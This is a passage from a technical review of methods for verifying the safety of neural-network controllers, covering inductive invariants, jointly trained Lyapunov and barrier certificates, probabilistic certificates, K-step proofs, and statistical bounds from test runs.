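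whiRL 2.0 proved that if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually increases its sending rate. This is a liveness property: something good eventually happens. The proof shows that Aurora cannot go through k successive states without increasing its rate. It needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually slows down if conditions stay poor needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

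The second system, Pensieve, picks the resolution of streamed video. Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve lowers the resolution before the end of a download if conditions are poor. The proof took about 20 minutes with k = 1, but they assumed that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

The most useful result for a certifier is a flaw in DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to processors. Without using the inputs that describe how busy the processors are, the tool proved that DeepRM ranks starting job 2 above waiting whenever the queue contains identical jobs, even if no processor is free. Earlier work had found individual examples of this mistake, and the proof shows that they are instances of a general pattern.

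Amir and colleagues also describe a search for invariants, but the invariants it finds are not inductive. In one case, the tool bounds how sharply Aurora can cut its sending rate under excellent conditions. It tries a limit, uses a network verifier to check whether any permitted input leads to a larger cut, and adjusts the limit by binary search. The resulting bound applies to a single decision. The search does not check which states follow from that decision, so it does not produce a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave.

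These bounds can still reveal differences between controllers that their rewards don't show. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora that earned similar rewards, and examined when each one failed to slow down under poor conditions. Some versions depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, while others depended on their absolute size.

### Grouping states by predicates

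Predicate abstraction divides the states into a finite number of groups. A predicate is a condition such as x ≤ 7, and two states belong to the same group if the same predicates hold in both. An arrow leads from one group to another if some state in the first has a successor in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a group containing an initial state to a group containing an unsafe state, the system is safe, and the groups reachable from those containing initial states together form an inductive invariant.

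*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapted this method to neural policies by drawing an arrow for an action only if the network chooses that action. For each arrow, a solver analyses only one decision, which keeps the queries small. But a person had to choose the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this choice.

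Their tool starts with no predicates and learns from false alarms. For example, let the level in a tank be a whole number from 0 to 9, starting at 3, with 9 unsafe. The policy adds one unit at levels 0 to 5 and removes one at levels 6 and 7. At level 8 it makes a mistake and adds one. This system is safe because the level never gets above 6. The tool would prove it as follows:

1. Without predicates there is one group, which contains both the initial and the unsafe state. The tool adds the predicate "the level is at least 9", which gives the groups 0–8 and 9.
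2. There is an arrow from the first group to the second, because the policy adds a unit at level 8. The tool checks whether the initial state could take this path. Adding one to 3 does not give 9, so the path is a false alarm.
3. The tool works out what would have to be true before the action for the level to be 9 afterwards, and adds the predicate "the level is at least 8". The groups are now 0–7, 8 and 9.
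4. Only level 7 could lead from the first group to level 8, and there the policy removes a unit. There is no arrow out of the first group, so the levels 0 to 7 form an inductive invariant.

A second kind of false alarm occurs when the plant allows every step of the path, but the network selects a different action from the one the path requires at one of the states. The tool then finds another state in the same group where the network does select the required action, and adds predicates that separate the two states. It repeats this as necessary, approximating the network's decision boundary with bounds on single variables.

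Given enough time and memory, this process always ends, because every variable is a whole number from a bounded range, so there are finitely many states, and each refinement splits at least one group. The guarantee does not extend to systems with real-valued variables, where groups can keep splitting forever. Vinzent and colleagues write that their approach could in principle handle continuous states, but all their experiments are on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and sliding numbered tiles.

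They tested 27 policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons and allowed 12 hours for each. Across all the settings they tried, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found real violations in 6, and reached no answer for 7. They then gave the same problems to nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, with the network written out as logical constraints. None of its six algorithms proved any policy safe, although five of them can do so in principle. nuXmv did find a violation in all six unsafe policies, and was faster than the new tool on three of them.

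The comparison shows that a verifier needs to treat the network specially to prove anything, but not how the tool compares with other methods designed for networks. The tool proved the smallest block-stacking policy safe in seconds, but the 8-puzzle policy with layers of 64 neurons took almost the whole 12 hours. Vinzent and colleagues estimate that the tool can currently handle about 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

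### Learning coordinates in which a box works

In all these methods, either a person or a refinement loop has to find the right shape for the invariant. Song and colleagues instead fix the shape as a cube and search for a change of coordinates in which the cube is forward-invariant.

A variation of the rotating system shows why this can work. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and also shrinks it by 10%. Still no box is forward-invariant, because the shrinking only partly makes up for the widening that the rotation causes. A disc is forward-invariant, but α,β-CROWN only accepts boxes. Now define new coordinates by multiplying x and y by

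√(x² + y²) / max(|x|, |y|)

The change of coordinates leaves points on the axes where they are and moves all other points outwards, turning each disc around the origin into a square. One step of the system takes this square into a square 10% smaller, so a box is forward-invariant in the new coordinates.

With two variables we can find such coordinates by hand. Song and colleagues train an invertible neural network to find them. This is a network T that assigns each state s a point z = T(s), and whose structure guarantees an inverse T⁻¹ that recovers s from z. If the closed loop takes s to F(s), then in the new coordinates it takes z to

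T(F(T⁻¹(z)))

The controller is part of F and does not change. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the cube where every coordinate of z is between −1 and 1.
2. Train T so that runs starting in the cube stay there. The training simulates three steps from many points in the cube and penalises any that end up outside a slightly smaller cube, 0.5% narrower. It concentrates on the boundary, on points where gradient search finds large violations, and on points that caused trouble earlier.
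3. Ask α,β-CROWN to prove that every point in the cube has its successor in the cube. If it succeeds, the states that T maps into the cube form a forward-invariant set of the original system. If not, the method reports failure.

Training tests only finitely many points, so the proof depends entirely on the third step. The margin in the second step allows for the slight looseness of the verifier's bounds.

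The experiments use three plants without disturbances: a pendulum with two state variables, a cart-pole with four, and a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically with six. Song and colleagues trained 20 controllers for the pendulum, 20 for the cart-pole and 5 for the aircraft. The method found a forward-invariant set for each of the 45.

The baseline for comparison was a method by Yang and colleagues that normally trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, modified so that it could not change the controller. It found no forward-invariant set for any of the 45 controllers. This baseline is weak, because the original method makes its proofs succeed by adjusting the controller. The 45 successes are more informative than the comparison, because they show that finished controllers from a standard training library can have provable forward-invariant sets even though nobody trained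 them with a proof in mind.

In 2021, Bacci and colleagues searched for invariants for networks that were already trained, leaving the networks unchanged. Song and colleagues do not cite that paper, and their statement that, to their knowledge, nobody else has addressed exactly this problem is too strong. Bacci and colleagues' method needs a hand-made template for difficult plants and only handles policies that choose from a list of actions. Song and colleagues' new contribution appears to be learning the invariant's shape automatically, although experts still supply a preferred centre and size for the set.

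### From a forward-invariant set to a safety proof

Bacci and colleagues start from the initial states and check for unsafe states as they search, so a successful search gives a complete safety proof. Song and colleagues prove only the inductive condition. Their experiments define no initial or unsafe states, so they do not check the initial and safe conditions or prove any of the 45 controllers safe.

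The sizes of the sets suggest that both checks could fail. For the aircraft, the sets have only 0.016% to 0.025% of the volume that the experts preferred. In some directions they are wider than the experts asked for, but a typical set fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box around it, so it must be very thin or have a complicated shape. A box of initial states large enough to be useful may not fit inside.

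The cart-pole sets have the opposite problem. Song and colleagues took the cart-pole from Gymnasium, a library of simulated control tasks, where the third state variable is the pole's angle. In the median set, this angle spans 0.63 radians, or 36 degrees. Bacci and colleagues count a state as unsafe when the pole is more than 12 degrees from upright, so a safe set can span at most 24 degrees. At least half of the 20 sets therefore contain states that are unsafe by that standard.

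A verifier could run both checks in the new coordinates by proving that T maps all initial states into the cube and that T⁻¹ maps no point of the cube to an unsafe state. If the second check fails, shrinking the cube is not enough, because a smaller cube may no longer be forward-invariant. The training would have to account for the safety limits from the start, for example by penalising points of the cube that correspond to unsafe states. The current training penalises runs that leave the cube and sets that drift from the preferred centre, but not sets that contain unsafe states.

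## Third position: train the controller and its certificate together

Ordinary reinforcement learning does nothing to make a network easy to prove safe, so verifying the network afterwards often fails. Engineers who are still training the controller can instead train it together with its proof. If the proof fails, they can change either one.

The proof is a neural certificate, a second network that serves as the barrier certificate or Lyapunov function. Gradient descent can adjust the controller and the certificate at the same time, whereas the convex solver of Zhu and colleagues needed a fixed program. However, training may never find a valid pair, even if one exists.

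### Turning the conditions into a loss

A Lyapunov function V must be zero at the goal state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. A training program can measure how badly a state s violates the last condition:

loss(s) = max(0, V(s′) − V(s) + δ)

Here s′ is the state that follows s under the policy, and δ is a small margin. The loss is zero if V falls by at least δ from s to s′. Otherwise, gradient descent reduces the loss by changing V or by changing the policy, which changes s′. A barrier certificate needs similar terms for the initial and unsafe states.

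The first two conditions need no training, because one can build them into V. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

V(s) = |φ(s) − φ(s\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(s − s\*)‖₁

where φ is an ordinary network, s\* is the goal state, ε is a small positive number, R is a trainable matrix and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Both terms are zero at the goal and never negative, and the second is positive everywhere else, whatever numbers the training produces.

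To get from V to a safety proof, choose a box of safe states, and let S be the part of the box where V is below some threshold ρ. If every state in S has a successor that is also in the box and has no higher V, then no run that starts in S leaves it. S is therefore an inductive invariant for any set of initial states inside it.

### Zero loss on samples

Training evaluates the loss at finitely many states. When the loss reaches zero, the condition holds at those states, but it may fail between them.

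Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) show in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that simulated runs can succeed even when the certificate is invalid. After the first stage of training, every cart-pole controller passed a test on simulated runs from its estimated safe region. Yet a gradient search found states where V did not fall, so none of the certificates was valid. After the full training on a 12-variable quadrotor model, more than a million simulated runs all converged, but longer searches still often found violations.

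A sound verifier can also reject a valid certificate, as Preciado (2026) points out in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*. His verifier evaluates the violation on a grid. If the violation changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, then a value of at most −Lτ at every grid point proves that the violation is never positive. With L = 5 and τ = 0.01, the violation must be at most −0.05 at every grid point, so the verifier rejects a valid certificate whose violation is −0.03 at one of them. Training therefore has to produce a certificate that satisfies its conditions with a margin, which a loss on samples does not guarantee.

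### Training on counterexamples

The older of the two main training schemes is CEGIS, in which each failed check supplies new training data. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe a recent version. They note that joint training from random weights often fails, because a random controller may make the system unstable, so they work in three phases:

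1. Train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator.
2. Train V to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for this controller.
3. Train both together, using gradient search to find states that violate the conditions. Then ask a mixed-integer solver for a proof. If it fails, add the states it returns to the training data and repeat this phase.

With an ordinary network as V, the third phase took an average of 5.4 rounds on each of two test systems, a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, so gradient search alone had usually missed some violations. With a network whose value must stay between two fixed multiples of the squared distance to the goal, the phase took an average of one round on the pendulum and 1.4 on the vehicle.

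Ledesma Martin and Pauli also extend the proof beyond the training region by checking successive rings around it, without retraining. On the pendulum, the constrained network then gave an average proven region of 821, compared with 324 for a quadratic function. On the vehicle, the quadratic function gave the larger region, 55.8 compared with 24.2, so the more flexible neural certificate does not always prove more. The proofs also leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal, where V falls too little for the solver to confirm it, so they do not show that runs converge to the goal itself.

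In 2024, Yang and colleagues greatly reduced the computation CEGIS needs. Earlier methods called an SMT or mixed-integer solver during training to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues used only gradient search during training, and used α,β-CROWN for the proof afterwards.

Yang and colleagues also require V to fall only within S, which is all the proof needs, and they let S touch the sides of the box. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the chosen box, and then took the largest region of the form "V is below ρ" that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system with two variables that both shrink by 10% at every step, with V = x² + y² and the box where |x| and |y| are at most 1. The earlier approach verifies only the disc of radius 1, while theirs verifies the whole square. On a quadrotor model with six variables, training worked only with the new requirement,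 because under the old one gradient search always found another counterexample.

The method also produced what Yang and colleagues describe as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers that see only sensor readings. Such a controller needs a third network, called an observer, to estimate the state. The certificate must also cover the estimation error. Their hardest case was a quadrotor that measures its surroundings with a six-ray laser scanner. The system has eight variables, including the estimation errors, and verification took 8.9 hours.

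Joint training has to change the controller, which is why it failed on all the finished controllers of Song and colleagues. It is therefore an option for the company that builds a controller, but not for a regulator who is not allowed to alter it.

### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

CEGIS removes violations at individual states, but the verifier has to bound the violation over whole boxes, and these bounds may remain loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with certified training, which includes the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each box in the loss. Bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower the bound.

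The two-variable system, with x′ = y and y′ = x + u, shows what this does to a controller. Let the policy have an adjustable weight k:

u = −k ReLU(x) + k ReLU(−x)

Training starts from k = 1.5, with the goal of proving that the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1 is inductive. Over the whole square, interval bounds limit u to between −k and k, and so limit |y′| to 1 + k. This bound exceeds the permitted value of 1 by k, so gradient descent lowers k to zero. The proof then succeeds, but the controller always outputs zero, and x and y swap values at every step.

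If the program first cuts the square at x = 0, the bounds on the right half put y′ between −k and 1, so lowering k to 1 is enough. This controller is better than the original because it brings the system to rest in two steps. With four strips, the bounds are already tight enough at k = 1.5, so training doesn't change the controller. Certified training has to change the controller more when the bounds are looser, so that it passes verification.

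For this reason, Shi and colleagues cut the boxes during training. After each pass through the data, they halve every box whose bound still allows a violation, choosing the variable where the cut reduces the loss most. On the six-variable quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million in 1.5 hours of training. By then the bounds ruled out violations in 95.6% of the boxes, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest by cutting them further. Verification took 49 seconds starting from the training boxes and 144 seconds starting from scratch. For the quadrotor with the laser scanner, α,β-CROWN found a proof in 0.8 hours from the training boxes but found none in 12 hours from scratch.

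*A Tutorial* on α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues reports a more modest benefit from certified training. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained by CEGIS. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) applies the idea to contraction metrics, distance measures under which neighbouring runs approach each other. These are useful for controllers that must follow a moving target.

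Training a controller to be provable can reduce its performance. The controller with k = 0 is an extreme case, though a Lyapunov condition would rule it out by requiring the system to settle. The losses used by Yang and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues have no term for reward, energy use or comfort. Their experiments measure the size of the proven region and the verification time, so they cannot show how much reward is lost by making a controller provable. The closest measurements are for VESPA's decision trees, whose average return fell on CartPole but rose on MountainCar. A fair test for neural controllers would train the same network with and without the certificate and compare the returns.

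### The size of the proven region

A training program can satisfy the Lyapunov condition trivially by making V so large that almost no state lies below the threshold ρ. Shi and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises a small region. The table gives their proven regions, and those of Yang and colleagues, as a share of the box that Shi and colleagues used for each system. Its times are for verification only.

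| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues: share | Time | Shi and colleagues: share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42% | 33 s | 88% | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 51% | 39 s | 58% | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 27% | 94 s | 52% | 5.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 8.4% | 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 0.9% | 16 s |
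| Quadrotor | 6 | 0.06% | 1.1 h | 1.0% | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, laser scanner | 8 | 0.0007% | 8.9 h | 0.11% | 0.8 h |

The small shares for the larger systems understate how wide the regions are, because volume falls much faster than width when there are many variables. A six-dimensional box with 1% of the volume of another can still be 46% as wide in every direction. By the same calculation, the sixteenfold gain in volume on the quadrotor is a gain of about 60% in width. Whether the region is large enough depends on where the system has to start, and an engineer can use the verifier to check that the region contains all the initial states.

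Li, Zhong and colleagues obtained much larger regions in 2025 by no longer fixing the box in advance. Their method uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is 0 at the goal and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system converges to the goal. During training, half of the samples come from inside the current estimate of this region and half from states outside it where the function is close to 1. Training needs both kinds because the region would collapse if all samples came from outside and would not grow if they all came from inside. The program also simulates runs and enlarges the box to include every state that converging runs visit. A second stage then uses CEGIS to remove counterexamples.

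On the cart-pole, this gave an average proven region of 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method, and the proof took 21 hours. On the six-variable quadrotor, the average region was 150,000 times larger than before, or about seven times as wide in each direction. This larger region is not proven, and Li and colleagues report only that a strong gradient search found no counterexample in it. They did prove, in 58 hours, that no run leaves the part of the region where V is at most 0.2. This weaker result is the useful one for safety, which does not require runs to converge.

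### Set-based training

In the methods so far, a separate verifier makes the final check. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) remove the need for this step in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. Their loss covers all the relevant states at once, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

They work with systems that move continuously, and train a barrier certificate B that must be falling wherever it equals zero. The loss has one part for each of the three barrier conditions:

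- max(0, ε − the lower bound of B on the unsafe states);
- max(0, the upper bound of B on the initial states);
- for each piece of a set that encloses the states where B is zero, max(0, ε + the upper bound on B's rate of change).

The bounds come from passing whole sets through the network, using only conservative approximations. If the sum is zero, each part is zero, and all three conditions hold. B must be strictly decreasing where it is zero, so its gradient cannot vanish there. This avoids the flaw in Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 theorem.

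The third part takes the most computation, because the set where B is zero changes whenever the weights do. At each training step, the program divides the state space into pieces and keeps only those where B might be zero.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine variables, with ten random starts for each. All 130 runs ended in a proof, after an average of 0.5 to 19 seconds depending on the system. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 70% of its runs on a linear system with six variables and 80% on one with eight. On the eight-variable system it took 48 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for set-based training. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues call it consistently slower. On one of these four, whose dynamics contain an exponential function, FOSSIL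 took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

The perfect success rate also depends on choosing the right settings for each system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested three of the systems further, varying the network and the number of pieces. On the exponential system, a purely linear network never succeeded, and no network succeeded with the coarsest division into pieces. More layers did not always help. On a linear system with four variables, the linear network succeeded every time, while the deepest one succeeded in 30% to 50% of runs. When the loss does not reach zero, the user cannot tell whether the system is unsafe or the settings are wrong.

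This method trains only the certificate and leaves the system unchanged, so a regulator could in principle apply it to a finished controller. However, none of the 13 systems contains a neural controller, and enclosing one would loosen the bounds.

### Certificates for random disturbances

All these proofs assume the worst-case disturbance, which can make safety impossible to prove even when that worst case is very unlikely. Suppose that in the two-variable system, with the original policy u = −1.5x, a fault doubles the action at any step with probability 1/4. Then y′ is −2x after a fault and −0.5x otherwise. A long enough series of faults drives almost any state past the limit |x| = 1, so no inductive invariant exists for any set of initial states with nonzero width. But such a series is rare, and we would like to know its probability.

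Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, train controllers for such systems together with a supermartingale certificate. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. To bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state by p, the certificate V has to meet four conditions:

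- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s;
- V(s) ≤ p for every initial state s;
- V(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s;
- from every safe state s, the expected value of V(s′) is at most V(s).

We can prove the bound by stopping each run when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of V then never rises above its starting value, which is at most p. If a fraction q of runs have become unsafe by a given time, V is at least 1 on those runs and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least q. Therefore q is at most p. This holds for any length of time, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most p.

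For the system with faults, let |x| and |y| be at most 1/16 at the start, and try V = |x| + |y|. After one step, the expected value is

|y| + (1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.5)|x| = |y| + 0.875|x|

which is at most V. On the initial states V is at most 1/8, and on the unsafe states it exceeds 1. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is therefore at most 12.5%.

We can get a tighter bound from a certificate that raises |x| and |y| to the power 1.585 before adding them. A doubling then becomes a factor of 3 and a halving becomes a factor of 1/3. The expected factor is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1, so the fourth condition still holds. V is now at most 2/81 on the initial states, which lowers the bound to 2.5%. The true probability from the worst initial state is about 0.8%. We can find the right power by hand here, but for a larger system a neural certificate has to learn this kind of shape.

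Checking the fourth condition requires a bound on an expected value. With only two outcomes, the expected value is a simple sum. For a continuous disturbance, the verifier can divide the disturbance's range into cells, multiply the highest possible V in each cell by the cell's probability, and add the results. It can then cover the states with a grid and add a safety margin, as Preciado does.

A proof that the risk is at most one in a million requires V to be a million times higher on the unsafe states than on the initial ones. Such a steep function can change a lot between neighbouring grid points, so the margin is large and the grid has to be very fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2025) trains the logarithm of the certificate instead, which turns a factor of a million into a difference of about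 14.

In the example, a bound for all time is possible because the effect of a fault shrinks along with the state. But wind doesn't weaken as a drone nears its goal. If random pushes of unlimited size continue forever, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe region, so the only valid bound on the probability of leaving, over all time, is 100%. A useful certificate must then be limited to a fixed number of steps or to the time until the system reaches its goal.

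## Fourth position: settle for bounded or probabilistic guarantees

An inductive invariant proves safety for all time only if the plant model always stays correct. For an outdoor drone, engineers must assume a maximum wind speed that no gust will ever exceed. Real gusts may exceed a low limit, but there may be no safety proof under a high one. Some researchers conclude that worst-case proofs for all time are the wrong target for most learned policies. They prefer a weaker guarantee about a realistic system to a strong one about an idealised system.

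They also point out that many missions are short. A docking spacecraft only has to stay safe until it docks. Weaker guarantees are also possible for policies that no verifier can analyse, because a bound from test runs does not depend on the network's size.

### Safety for a fixed number of steps

A K-step proof shows that from every state in a given initial set, the system avoids the unsafe set for its first K steps. The proof is still worst-case and covers infinitely many initial states, but it does not cover any step after K.

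Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, call safety proofs over a finite number of steps, K, more pragmatic than forward-invariant sets, which they describe as extremely challenging to use beyond the simplest dynamics. Their example is a drone that needs 50 steps to fly through a group of obstacles. They assume the plant is a known ReLU network, so K steps of the closed loop form one deep network whose output α,β-CROWN can bound.

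These bounds loosen as K grows, so Wu and colleagues train the policy to keep them tight. They start with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthen it, penalising the policy whenever the bounds touch the unsafe set. They also store regions that came close to failing at earlier steps and keep training on them, so that the policy doesn't lose its earlier proofs. If some initial states still lack a proof after training, they fine-tune copies of the policy for those states. Each run then uses a copy with a proof for its initial state.

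The table compares the results with the best of five other training methods on each measure.

| System | Variables | Steps proved | Best other method | Average reward | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
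| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The step counts include only steps proved for every initial state, which makes some of the other methods look worse than they are. On lane following, one of them proved 80 steps for 99.8% of the initial region, but its count is 7 because of the remaining 0.2%.

Full episodes last 500 steps, so the proofs cover 3% to 16% of an episode. For the rest, Wu and colleagues rely on simulations from ten million sampled initial states, none of which failed. They concede their guarantee is clearly weaker than forward invariance.

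The braking car shows how much weaker a bounded guarantee can be. Suppose the car is 100 metres from an obstacle and travels at 30 metres per second. A proof of safety for the next three seconds succeeds even if the policy never brakes, because the car covers only 90 metres in that time. The car is then 10 metres from the obstacle and needs 56 metres to stop, so no controller can prevent a collision.

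### Learning the plant from data

Wu and colleagues' method requires an exact plant model. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to predict the plant's behavior and compare its predictions with 1,000 new runs. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn the errors into a margin for each step. With probability at least 90%, the errors on a further run stay within all the margins. This guarantee holds for any plant and any prediction network, but only if the further run comes from the same distribution as the 1,000.

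Next, they draw N more initial states at random. For each one, they check whether the predicted states, widened by the margins, avoid the unsafe set for K steps. If a share v of the initial states passes, their theorem gives

probability of K safe steps ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

α is the permitted chance that a run leaves the margins, and δ is the permitted chance that the N samples are misleading. With their settings of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is at most (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, even if every initial state passes. The real probability may be much higher, but a guarantee that allows a 17% chance of failure is not enough for a vehicle. A smaller α would raise the maximum bound but also widen the margins, so fewer initial states would pass.

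The theorem also assumes that the 90% holds for each initial state, but conformal prediction ensures it only on average over initial states. If the runs that leave the margins all start from states that passed, the result is v minus 10 percentage points instead of 0.9 times v. When v is 50%, this lowers the result from 45% to 40%, before the allowances for sampling.

The experiments covered seven systems, the largest with 72 state variables. On CartPole, the method gave useful bounds for at least 50 steps, while policies from five other training methods had no useful bounds beyond 20. On the drone tasks, two of the other methods also had good safety bounds for long horizons, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still, and these drones earned hardly any reward.

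### Bounds from test runs

Testing can give a guarantee without a plant model or access to the network's weights. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs drops to 5% when the failure rate p is about 0.003. So 1,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% per run. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in n patients. If n is more than 30, they can use 3/n as the upper limit.

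The seven bare networks from Zhu and colleagues that never failed in 1,000 simulated runs could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. A fast simulator can do that many, but a robot that needs a minute per run would take nearly six years.

Physical tests are usually far smaller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of only 83.2% on the success rate, at a two-sided confidence level of 95%. Distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 trials of each.

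*Physical AI* also warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. This can invalidate the calculation. Suppose an engineer does 100 runs on each of ten days, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the day's lighting. The 1,000 runs then amount to ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of bad days is 26%.

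Some recent work extends these bounds to more general questions. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies a vendor's policy as a black box, using 10,000 simulated runs for each combination of policy and disturbance. It bounds the average value of each performance measure, and the certificate applies only within a stated range of operating conditions. Each bound is looser because all of them have to hold at once. With 20 conditions and no failures in 10,000 runs of each, a standard correction raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.06%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that a policy reaches a chosen level of performance on a new task. The bound accounts for the limited number of sample tasks and of runs on each, but the new task has to come from the same distribution as the samples.

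Engineers can also use falsification, which searches for a failing run. It often finds bugs faster than random testing, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, it gives no guarantee if it finds nothing. The 3/n rule does not apply either, because the search does not sample runs at random.

### The share of states where a policy errs

Another approach samples states instead of runs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a tool that maps where a network chooses a safe action. It draws 3,500 random states from a box and runs the network on each. It lists the box as safe if every action is safe, and as unsafe if every action is unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on both halves.

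The statistics are the same as for test runs. If more than 0.5% of a box's volume is unsafe, the chance that all 3,500 samples are safe is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of accepting even one such box is below 0.1%. So, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of every box accepted as safe is unsafe.

This is much faster than computing an exact answer. For one network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to list boxes that cover 78.5% of the input space. An exact count took almost four hours and found that 79.1% was safe. The tool also handled robot navigation networks with 22 inputs in about a minute or less.

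A policy that makes mistakes in only a small share of the state space can still make them in a large share of runs. Suppose a robot crosses a room 10 metres long, and its policy makes a mistake only in a strip 5 centimetres wide that runs from wall to wall across its path. The strip covers 0.5% of the floor, but the robot must pass through it every time it crosses the room.

### What the 2026 survey found

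The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues classifies verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they analyse single decisions or whole runs, and how strong their guarantees are. Only three of the methods it lists analyse whole runs.

The survey also compares exact and probabilistic mapping tools, using measurements from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025). Both kinds of tool map the region where a network makes a particular decision. The paper introduces RF-ProVe, which uses many shallow decision trees to propose boxes and then tests each box by sampling. Coverage is the share of the region that the boxes contain, and error is the share of the boxes' volume that lies outside it. VCAS is a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, and in Dubins rejoin an aircraft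 has to join another in formation.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 s |
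| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

On VCAS, the probabilistic tools took less than a second, while the exact method took almost two hours. Most of this speedup comes from accepting 90% coverage rather than from accepting errors. PREMAP uses guaranteed bounds, so its boxes contain no errors, and it was already about 500 times faster than the exact method. Allowing a small error made RF-ProVe about 40 times faster than PREMAP. The probabilistic approach has a clearer advantage on Dubins rejoin, where the exact method could not handle the network and only RF-ProVe reached the 90% coverage target.

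What 90% coverage means depends on which region the tool maps. If it maps the safe states, engineers can treat everything outside the boxes as unsafe, and the only loss is that some safe states are ruled out. If it maps the unsafe states, a tenth of them lie outside the boxes, so engineers cannot treat that area as safe. A partial map of the unsafe states can help them choose where to retrain a policy, but it cannot certify that the policy is safe.

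All these measurements concern single decisions. The survey found no standard benchmark for methods that analyse whole runs, and attributes this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and properties over time. As a result, published figures cannot show how a K-step proof, a conformal bound and an inductive invariant compare on the same problem.

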